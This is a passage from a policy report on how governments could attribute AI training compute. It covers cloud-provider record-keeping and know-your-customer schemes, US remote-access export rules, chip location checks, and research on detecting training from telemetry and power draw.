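The simplest proposal, which Ansari attributes to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, is an early warning. Each provider would count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the reporting threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. If the warning were set at 40% of 10²⁶ FLOP, all three providers in the example would raise one after about 72 days of the 90-day run. At 60%, none would. A lower fraction catches smaller shares but also flags more customers whose work is of no interest, and someone still has to combine the providers' warnings.

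Avellar and Grunewald go further, proposing that cloud providers report the FLOP each customer used twice a year, with billing and utilisation records as support. The reports would go to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. They also propose a platform where cloud companies could share information, modelled on a US arrangement that lets banks exchange signs of fraud. Banks that compare accounts may recognise a pattern that none of them would notice alone.

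The proposal is meant to enforce possible limits on what foreign cloud companies that buy American chips may sell, so it would not by itself cover OpenAI's or Anthropic's contracts with American clouds. Because reports would come only twice a year, a run that ended in March would not appear until after June. To keep the burden down, Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking only customers above a certain number of chip-hours per quarter. If that threshold applied at each provider separately, it would recreate the original gap. With a threshold of 40 million H100-hours a quarter, for example, none of the three providers would have to report the customer.

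Heim and colleagues suggest that providers protect customers' privacy by reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This runs into a similar difficulty, because a provider that has supplied 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no such grounds until it learns about the other two. The suggestion therefore depends on their other proposal, a secure exchange between providers that reveals as little as possible about each customer. Secure hardware can already help one party prove a fact about its data without showing the data, but Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested these techniques for checking AI workloads in commercial use.

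Competition is probably the most serious commercial obstacle. Google supplies Anthropic with compute, owns a stake in the company and competes with it. If cloud companies shared customer totals directly, Google would learn how much compute Anthropic rents from Amazon. Heim and colleagues also warn that sharing details of customers' training runs could raise antitrust problems. A neutral body that received every provider's figures and returned only an alert would disclose much less, though the providers would have to trust it with some of their most sensitive commercial data.

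Privacy law adds another difficulty when customers are abroad. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on customers in allied countries to those countries' own governments. This would ease the legal conflict but divide the records among several governments. Officials could add up the compute of a German developer using American, French and Japanese providers only if the governments exchanged the reports or sent them all to Germany.

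## What chip sellers and data-centre site reports can show

A government could collect information on compute from the companies that sell chips, the cloud providers that rent them out or the developers that use them. Sellers are the easiest to supervise because a handful of companies, led by Nvidia, supply most AI chips, while dozens of clouds rent them out.

### What a seller's records contain

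A seller knows who bought its chips, which models and how many they bought, and where it delivered them. An official can work out the buyer's capacity from that. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips amount to about 25,000 H100e. But the seller has no routine way of knowing whether the buyer later resold the chips, who rents them or what the chips are running.

The buyer may not be the company that will own the chips. Nvidia supplies many of its chips to manufacturers that build them into servers, so an official may also need the server maker's records to find the data centre that received them. Chips are also sold before they are put to use. On Epoch AI's estimates, counting every chip sold by the end of 2025 as working would have overstated the world's capacity by between a quarter and two-thirds.

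A chip seller's records don't show when a data centre changes tenants, because no chips are sold. They would still show SpaceX as the holder of the chips at Colossus 1, although Anthropic has rented the site since May 2026. The records are more useful when a developer obtains hardware without going through a cloud company. For example, Anthropic's five-year equipment leases should appear in the books of a supplier or leasing company.

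Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, may illustrate the limits of chip sales records. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a claim from the news site TechCrunch that the US government wanted to put the company on an export blacklist. This second-hand report is weak evidence, and it does not establish who used Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia's sales records would show what Megaspeed bought, but an investigator would need Megaspeed's own customer accounts to find the users.

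### Reports by site

A site report gives a data centre's location and power. H.R. 9183, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to sites above 50 megawatts. If the threshold refers to IT power, a site at 50 megawatts could hold about 34,500 H100s, or enough GB200s to provide 1.75 times as much computing capacity. The report would therefore also need to give the type of chip to show how much the site can compute.

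The power threshold suits the H100 generation quite well, but a fixed threshold covers less as chips become more efficient. At 40% utilisation, 34,500 H100s would take about 85 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. A 27-megawatt site with GB200s could do the same work in 90 days, but it would fall below the power threshold and would not have to report.

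Site reports do not identify tenants either. A single power figure for the whole Abilene campus would combine OpenAI's compute with Microsoft's, and Crusoe or Oracle could report separate figures for each building without naming OpenAI.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100), according to The Vanguard USA, a little-known outlet. This is evidence that Malaysia plans such a rule, not that one is already in force.

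Collecting figures on both chip imports and power use would let officials check one against the other. A site that had imported 10,000 H100s should need about 14.5 megawatts of IT power. If its computing equipment drew 30 megawatts, that would be enough to run more than 10,000 additional, undeclared H100s. If it drew only 5 megawatts, most of the imported chips might be idle, in storage or in another country.

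### Checking where a chip is

Chips can move after delivery, so some proposals would have them prove their location. In one common design, each chip holds a secret key that it uses to sign messages. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which sets a limit:

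**maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2**

A correct reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds puts the chip less than 500 kilometres away. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, as long as nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, since congestion or an indirect route can also cause delay.

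Nvidia introduced location checks for overseas clouds in November 2026. These can help detect smuggling but not remote use. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay where the seller delivered them and would pass every location check.

### How US export controls reached remote users

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China made this kind of rental attractive. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of importers of advanced American chips as the controls on China tightened, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company would only rent.

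BIS tried a much broader approach in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. According to *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a 2025 article on Mondaq, eighteen allies could have received unlimited quantities, arms-embargoed countries would normally have been refused, and every other country would have had a default allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

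TPP is the measure of chip performance in US export rules. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 8-bit numbers, this gives:

**1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP**

The allocation of 790 million TPP per country was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it introduced no replacement framework for a year and a half.

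The replacement, an interim final rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of some two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

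Whether the remote-access rule applies therefore depends on the data centre's customers. A supplier may need a licence to send chips to a Japanese cloud company if a Chinese company rents enough of its capacity, even though the supplier could otherwise ship the same chips without one.

### The 12,000,000 TPP line

National Law Review works out how much hardware it takes to cross the line:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
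|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small amount of compute for a frontier developer. The 758 H100s would draw about 1.1 megawatts of IT power, and renting them for a year at $1.80 an hour would cost about $12 million. At 40% utilisation they would perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP a year, so reaching 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. The line is also less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each recipient import every year without a licence.

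The older allowance applied to shipments, while the new threshold applies to the access that a data centre gives to restricted companies. Under the new rule, a supplier would not need a licence on this ground to ship 50,000 H100s to a data centre with no restricted customers.

### Whose use counts

The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond the customer who signs the contract. A Singapore subsidiary is covered if its ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese company also cannot avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary such as a reseller, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, it also covers customers outside the restricted countries that train models for a restricted company or supply it with models.

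Data centres will find that last category hard to detect because they normally cannot see a customer's code or data. They may have to rely on the customer to say who a model is for.

The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", which operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. They need only a digital connection, so the buildings can be far apart. For example, if a restricted company rents 300 H100s at each of three sites, each site supplies it with 4.7 million TPP, well below the licensing threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the supplier needs a licence.

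The rule is less clear about data centres with several restricted customers. National Law Review quotes wording that refers to access for "companies", which suggests that a data centre must add their compute together. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would then exceed the threshold. Katten describes the trigger as access for "a" restricted company and recommends tracking compute for each customer group. On that reading, each of the ten would be far below the threshold.

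The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre that had no restricted customers later gives such customers more than 12,000,000 TPP, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips that needs its authorisation. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies to whoever holds the chips, even a company that played no part in the original import, and the rule has no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate.

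### Customer checks passed up to the seller

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes being aware that such use is highly probable. BIS expects the supplier to obtain, and be able to produce, information about the data centre's checks on its customers. These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership, so that a restricted company cannot avoid them by setting up a subsidiary. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

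Sellers who previously had no reason to ask about tenants now have a strong one. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change of use could require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

But the rule does not create a register of tenants. Suppliers must keep information about the checks, and BIS can ask for it, but the law firms describe no general duty to file it. A data centre may also be able to show that it has no restricted customers above the threshold without naming its other customers.

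Under one exception, a supplier does not need a licence if the data centre provides the compute only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products or videos, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. According to Katten, the report identifies the customer and gives the amount of TPP and the checks performed. Any system that generates new text, images, video or code is excluded. The exception is one of the few places where the rule requires information about workload, although the supplier still depends on what the data centre and its customer disclose.

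### Existing services and the five added countries

A data centre that was already providing significant compute to restricted companies has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes the rule as saying that failure to do so would lead to "future export restrictions". WilmerHale says the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift or define "significant", though BIS probably means the 12,000,000 TPP line. Katten notes that the rule's introduction also appears to require a licence after the 90 days from operators with recommender customers.

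The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert chips to prohibited users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. The other firms' summaries omit it, perhaps because the firms count it under the licence requirements for older country groups that the rule restores.

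Chips for these five countries are exempt from this licence requirement if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The exemption requires monthly reports to BIS, but law firms differ on who must file them. Katten names the American recipients in its opening summary but the exporter in its main text, which gives a deadline of the first business day of the month after each transaction. WilmerHale names the supplier, and Morrison Foerster names "the exporter, reexporter, or transferor".

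The supplier almost certainly must file. The only contrary statement is in an article's summary, which the body of the article corrects, and Morrison Foerster's three terms are the standard export-law terms for parties that send or transfer an item. An American cloud company could still have to file when it is the sender, for example if it moves chips from its data centre in Singapore to one in Malaysia.

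### The dispute over past rentals

BIS also claims that some of these rentals already needed a licence before the new rule. It bases this on the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in a restricted country. BIS now reads that control as covering shipments to a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is a restricted company. "Primary" means more than half of the data centre's compute. BIS encourages companies that have violated this requirement to report themselves.

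The older test and the new line cover different arrangements, as three hypothetical data centres outside the United States show:

| Data centre | Restricted company's share | Over half (BIS's reading of the 2023 control) | Over 12,000,000 TPP (2026 rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 H100s, 9.5 million TPP | yes | no |
| 2,000 H100s | 1,500 H100s, 23.7 million TPP | yes | yes |
| 100,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s, 31.7 million TPP | no | yes |

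Many companies had good reason to believe that renting was lawful. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed the law needed to change. Congress has not passed the bill, so it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule.

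Supporters of the rule have also described it in ways that fit poorly with BIS's claim. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the closing of "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A loophole is usually something the law failed to prohibit. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes, more cautiously, that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access.

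Part of BIS's position can be reconciled with its earlier advice, because the advice concerned a service and the 2023 control concerns the export of chips. A cloud company could legally sell computing time even if its supplier broke the law by shipping chips it knew were mainly for one Chinese tenant. This argument is strongest when the data centre was built for that tenant, and much weaker when the chips were already installed before the tenant arrived, because nobody exported them for that tenant.

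Rule changes in 2025 added to the confusion. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the 2023 requirement to another section of the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule, companies could not be sure that the older requirement still applied. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that it did, including for subsidiaries outside China. That guidance concerned exports to those subsidiaries, not the rental of chips that someone else owns.

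The dispute affects how much officials will learn about past rentals. A company that reports itself tells BIS the customer, location and amount of compute, but it also accepts a disputed reading of the law that could expose it to penalties. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before reporting themselves.

### What BIS could learn about restricted users

Licence applications will probably be the most useful records. Unlike a normal sales record, an application to continue serving a Chinese company should identify the customer, the data centre and the amount of compute. BIS will review these applications case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial to most direct sales of advanced chips to restricted companies. Some rentals may therefore continue with BIS's approval, and BIS will have a record of them.

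But data centres can stop serving restricted customers or keep them below the licensing threshold, and then there may be no licence application. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected clouds. Each cloud supplies 11.1 million TPP, so none of them needs a licence on this ground. Together the 7,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, roughly the amount probably used to train GPT-4. Combining ten clouds in one training run would be difficult, and connecting them might make them "linked data centers". The developer could more easily use them for ten separate jobs.

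The records would also leave out chips that Chinese developers use inside China, so they could not give a developer's total. They could still help fill the gap that rentals abroad leave in Epoch AI's figures for China.

Another US rule appears to require more direct disclosure of remote users. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling chips of the H200's class to China. Under the Federal Register text, the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give BIS lists of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or whose parent companies are there. If that summary is accurate, BIS would receive the names of users without requesting a data centre's records, but only for chips sold under this rule.

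### Why the rule does not map US developers

The remote-access rule covers only data centres outside the United States, because chips installed inside the country are not exports. It therefore does not apply to OpenAI's site in Abilene, Amazon's campus in Indiana or SpaceX's Colossus sites. As written, it also does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre.

The customer's nationality excludes most of the remaining cases. If OpenAI rented 100,000 chips in Norway, the rule would not require a licence because of OpenAI's use, since neither its headquarters nor its parent is in a restricted country. The rule could cover an American developer that used a foreign data centre to train models for a restricted company or supply models to one, but a licence application would concern only that arrangement.

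The monthly reports on the five added countries do cover American companies, but they list recipients and products, not the customers who rent the chips. If Oracle received 10,000 chips in Malaysia, the supplier would report Oracle as the recipient, and the report would be the same whether Oracle later rented the chips to OpenAI, Anthropic or a bank.

The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule came closer to separating these roles. It created two kinds of authorisation for companies that build data centres abroad, because different parties may own the building, own the computing equipment, provide security and have access to the compute (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Authorised companies would have had to report to BIS. The November 2026 rule removed these authorisations from the regulations, as Holland & Knight notes.

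## What cloud providers can record about their customers

A cloud provider's ordinary business records link a named customer to particular chips for particular hours, which is most of the information that attribution requires. Chip sellers' records and export reports do not include this link.

### Records that feed the FLOP formula

Heim and colleagues used the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and six interviews with commercial providers to identify the records that providers hold. The table matches those records to the four terms of the formula for total FLOP.

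| Term | Record that supplies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The contract, and the log of machines the provider assigned | Includes chips that the customer leaves idle |
| Peak FLOP per second | The chip model in the order, with the maker's rated speed | The rated speed depends on the number format, which the customer chooses |
| Utilisation | Readings from the chips, or an estimate from power draw | Some providers do not collect the readings |
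| Seconds | Start and end times on the bill | A reservation also covers idle time |

Billing records are the most dependable information a cloud provider has about its customers. Providers charge some customers by the second or hour and others for capacity reserved for months, and customers have almost no way to alter either kind of record. Names, addresses and payment details are easier to fake, so a provider may record the right amount of compute under the wrong company's name.

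Utilisation is the weakest term. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for half a year and the provider assumes 40%:

**20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 15.7 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

Across the typical range of 30–50%, the total would be from 0.9 to 1.6 × 10²⁶, so the provider's assumption could determine whether this customer is above a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

Measuring utilisation is better than assuming it, but the provider has to choose the right measure. Nvidia's standard utilisation figure gives the share of time in which a chip is busy, not the share of its peak speed. A chip can be busy 95% of the time while it calculates at 40% of peak, and putting 95% into the formula would raise the total to 3.0 × 10²⁶. Ansari notes that H100s also have counters that track the FLOP themselves, but Nvidia designed these to find faults, not to prevent customers from falsifying them.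 Reading such detailed counters can also slow a workload considerably. One tool for doing so makes a workload take between 13 and 54 times as long, according to figures cited in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

A cheaper way for a provider to check whether a chip is working is to measure its power draw, which is much higher when the chip is in use. But power does not rise in proportion to speed, so the provider has to measure how the two are related for each chip model.

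Network records can lower the upper limit on a single training run, although the formula has no term for them. If the customer's 20,000 chips are split evenly among four clusters with no fast connection between them, an ordinary run can use only 5,000 chips, and the limit falls to about 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Telling training from inference

To find out what the customer did with its 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a provider can check the readings for patterns typical of particular workloads. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with the chips regularly exchanging data with each other but sending little to the outside world. A chatbot, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users.

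An often-repeated figure of 95% accuracy for software that recognises such patterns comes from an experiment that did not compare AI training with anything else. Ansari nonetheless describes the figure as accuracy in identifying AI training.

The data came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), for which Tang, Chen and colleagues ran and labelled 3,430 jobs on a research cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 chips, a model that is now several years old. Every job trained one of ten types of neural network, with 26 variants in total, including image and language models. The dataset contains seven kinds of sensor reading for each chip, such as memory use, temperature and power draw, and the challenge was to identify the network from them.

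*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports a classifier that reached 95% accuracy. Earlier attempts used a short sample from each job. Weiss and colleagues divided the whole job into 100 or 1,000 windows and calculated the average and variation of the readings in each, which improved accuracy by about five percentage points. The classifier's data included no inference jobs, so the result is not evidence that it could tell inference from training.

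The test may also have been easier than it seems, because records from the same job could appear in both the training and test data. Many of the 3,430 jobs used several chips, producing 19,481 chip records in total, and Weiss and colleagues divided these records at random between training and testing. Heim and colleagues add that real customers use more varied software and hardware than the researchers did, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

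Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 recordings of nine models of Nvidia chip running training, inference and other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Their classifier used nine basic readings, taken once a second, that any recent Nvidia chip provides without slowing down. It distinguished training from all other work, including inference, with 98.2% accuracy, identifying 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the rest.

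Even that low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a provider checks 1,000 customers, of whom 20 are training models, it would flag nearly all of the 20 and about 30 of the other 980. The procedure that Heim and colleagues propose reduces this problem by asking customers to declare their intended use. The provider then uses the classifier to check the declaration and follows up on doubtful cases.

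Customers may also try to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of tricks, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. For each family, they trained the classifier on the other 19 and tested it on that one. It did well on most families, but it caught less than 90% of the disguised training in five of them, and its accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%. Training is difficult to hide because it requires extra computation. After a model processes an example, the computer works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the example.

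The largest machines in this test had eight chips, so the results may not apply to a cluster of 50,000 chips. Even a perfect classifier would put a developer's experiments and its final training run in the same category. A provider would have to separate them by size, duration and the network traffic between chips, and it still would not know which model the customer was training.

### When one developer leases a whole campus

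A provider with a single customer on a site knows who uses the chips, but it can learn less from its other records about how they are used. When Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, the number of chips is fixed and the rental covers every hour, so the bill is the same whether Anthropic trains models, serves customers or leaves the machines idle. At 40% utilisation, the 276,000 H100e at the site could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. This upper limit on training compute is the same in every quarter, including one in which Anthropic only runs inference.

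The provider may still operate the machines and see how heavily they are used, as Oracle probably can at Abilene. If the developer brings its own machines, as Anthropic plans to do under Anthropic Direct, the landlord may know only the tenant's name and the site's power consumption. Anthropic would then hold most of the records a cloud provider would normally have.

Control over the software also affects how much an official can trust the readings. In an ordinary cloud, the customer's software runs on top of the provider's, so the provider can take readings from the chips without relying on the customer. A company that controls all the software on a site could turn off or fabricate the readings. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitoring such a company would require protection built into the chips.

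Measuring electricity from outside the machines avoids this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test on a single Nvidia H200, using a probe that measured its current ten million times a second. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings of models it had not seen before. The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, and a classifier prepared for such disguises caught at least 99% of the training in three of them.

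One meter for a whole site would be much more practical than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a method that detects training from the way a site's power draw rises and falls with each training step. The power changes this way because the chips in a large run calculate, exchange results and start the next step together. A meter that takes two readings a second can track these changes. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

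Of eight ways to hide the rhythm of training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training this way also took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since measured it, but only for simulated sites. Detection could be harder at a real campus that runs training, experiments and inference side by side. If the method works there, a landlord or power company could tell an official that a tenant was probably training a model, but not which model.

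### Customer checks and the four roles of a provider

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity. Microsoft proposed a similar duty for AI cloud providers, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how such a duty could work.

In this scheme, the chip-hour threshold that serves as an early warning also triggers an identity check. Before a customer crosses it, the provider must identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners. Under US financial rules, beneficial owners include anyone who controls a company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider also asks what the compute is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it. It checks the answers against official registers, keeps records and continues to watch for unexpected changes, such as a customer that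 said it would run models but seems to be training one.

The questions about owners and subletting address two of the main obstacles to attribution. A developer could not conceal its identity by renting through a subsidiary, and if Microsoft rented capacity from CoreWeave for another company's use, CoreWeave would have to ask who that company was. However, providers would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because they were on an export blacklist, had unclear funding or had close links to a country of concern, so the government would not get a list of all large customers.

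One suggested warning sign is a request for much more compute than today's leading models need. OpenAI or Anthropic might make such a request whenever they prepare a new model, so this criterion could put frontier developers in the reports even if they were doing nothing wrong.

Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold equal to the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. At $1.80 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, renting enough H100s for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP now costs about $25 million. A fixed threshold would cover more customers as computing gets cheaper, so Egan and Heim want the government to review it regularly.

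Banking history also shows that rules may achieve little without enforcement. US banks had to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but few did so until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and some customers began splitting their transactions to stay below the reporting threshold.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues included customer checks in a broader plan that gives cloud providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects a developer's models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about customers and their compute use. As a verifier, it checks what customers tell it. As an enforcer, it can restrict or cut off their access.

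The verifier role is the most useful for finding out who is training a particular model. Suppose a developer has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and says it trained several small models, none above the threshold. A record keeper could confirm only the total, but a verifier would compare the developer's account with each job's timing, chip count and network connections, and could refer any inconsistency to the regulator.

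Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a duty separate from the four roles. A law could require providers to keep records and hand them over only in an investigation, or it could require regular reports. The first approach discloses less about customers, but it is useful only once an official has a reason to ask.

### Reports of each customer's FLOP

For example, Avellar and Grunewald proposed in September 2026 that providers report FLOP totals twice a year. For each job, a provider would use the same four terms as the formula above, but count only the seconds when the chips were active. A provider that cannot measure utilisation could assume a standard value or estimate it from power draw. The provider would then add up all the customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours billed.

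Comparing a report with the bills would make it harder to leave out a large job, because the hours would not add up. It would not correct a wrong assumption about utilisation, because the billed hours are the same at 30% utilisation as at 50%. A standard utilisation value would at least make different providers' reports comparable.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated customer could get around it. This rating is their judgement, not a test result. The accreditation system for auditors does not exist yet, and BIS has few staff and outdated technology.

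Providers would have to report each customer's total compute, but not how much of it was used for training. A large developer's total of 10²⁷ FLOP could be mostly inference. The reports would be much more useful if they included the share of chip-hours that the provider classifies as training. If only a quarter of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example went to training, the largest possible training run would be about 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

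### What US law asks of cloud providers

The US government came close to imposing a regular reporting duty on American cloud providers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed new rules for them. The rules would have required the providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and their beneficial owners. They would also have required the reports on foreign customers' training runs that Executive Order 14110 called for.

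The proposal would have done little to help attribute OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute, because it left out American customers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the customer checks to American developers so that the government could compare the results with the developers' own reports.

The proposed reports on training runs lost their basis when the executive order was revoked in January 2025, and the proposal appears never to have become a final rule. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still listed audits of the compute that clouds supply to customers among the unused methods of enforcing export controls.

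BIS stated in May 2025 that American companies may need a licence to provide services for training AI models if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in an arms-embargoed country. This does not require providers to report their ordinary customers.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to advanced chips when that access threatens national security or foreign policy. Members of Congress introduced a House version in April 2025 and a Senate version in December. If the act passed, the rules BIS made would determine whether it received regular information about customers.

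The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 relies on voluntary reports, which could help when a provider notices something suspicious and wants to tell the government. But because providers could choose not to report, an absence of reports would not be evidence that no customer was training a large model.

### Duties in other countries

The European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT capacity, enough for about 345 H100s, to report their installed power, energy consumption and data traffic. The threshold is a hundred times lower than the 50 megawatts in H.R. 9183, the US bill on site reports, so the EU rule covers many more buildings. However, the reports were designed for environmental policy and do not cover customers' compute or identify the developers using the sites.

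European law relies on developers' own figures for training compute. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, who are not legally required to take part. Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all lacked an independent technical method for checking whether developers had disclosed their training runs.

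G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, is developing a framework to make the use of its compute more transparent, but this is a company initiative, not a general law.

Several countries require cloud companies to detect and report images of child sexual abuse, and some require telecommunications companies to keep records of their customers' activities for a fixed time. These laws would be precedents for a duty to record compute, although they were not written to reveal how much capacity a company has.

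### Confidentiality and the limits of government power

Customers pay cloud companies to keep their work private, and some providers sell services in which even the provider cannot see the customer's data. Egan and Heim warn that the industry would react strongly to rules that significantly weakened this privacy, citing Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over access to customers' data.

A provider can count chip-hours without looking at code or data, which answers the concern about the content of a customer's work. But the total can be a trade secret. Governments would need to protect reports of these totals, because a leak would reveal to competitors how much compute a developer had.

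Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some readings from individual machines could expose details of a customer's data. The same readings also help distinguish training from inference. A sensible compromise would be for the provider to classify the workload itself, report only the result, and keep the readings in case of a later investigation.

Privacy law is less of an obstacle to recording information about companies than about individuals. The European Union's data protection rules, for example, mainly protect individuals, and the customers in question are a small number of large firms. Privacy objections applied much more strongly to the Commerce Department's proposal to identify every foreign customer, however small.

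The US government's legal powers are a more serious limit. The emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal apply to dealings with foreigners and require the president to maintain a state of national emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from American companies to assess the country's industrial base, and the Biden administration used it to require reports from developers. Heim and colleagues argue that it does not provide for permanent reporting and verification. Requiring regular reports on American developers' rented compute would therefore probably take a new law.

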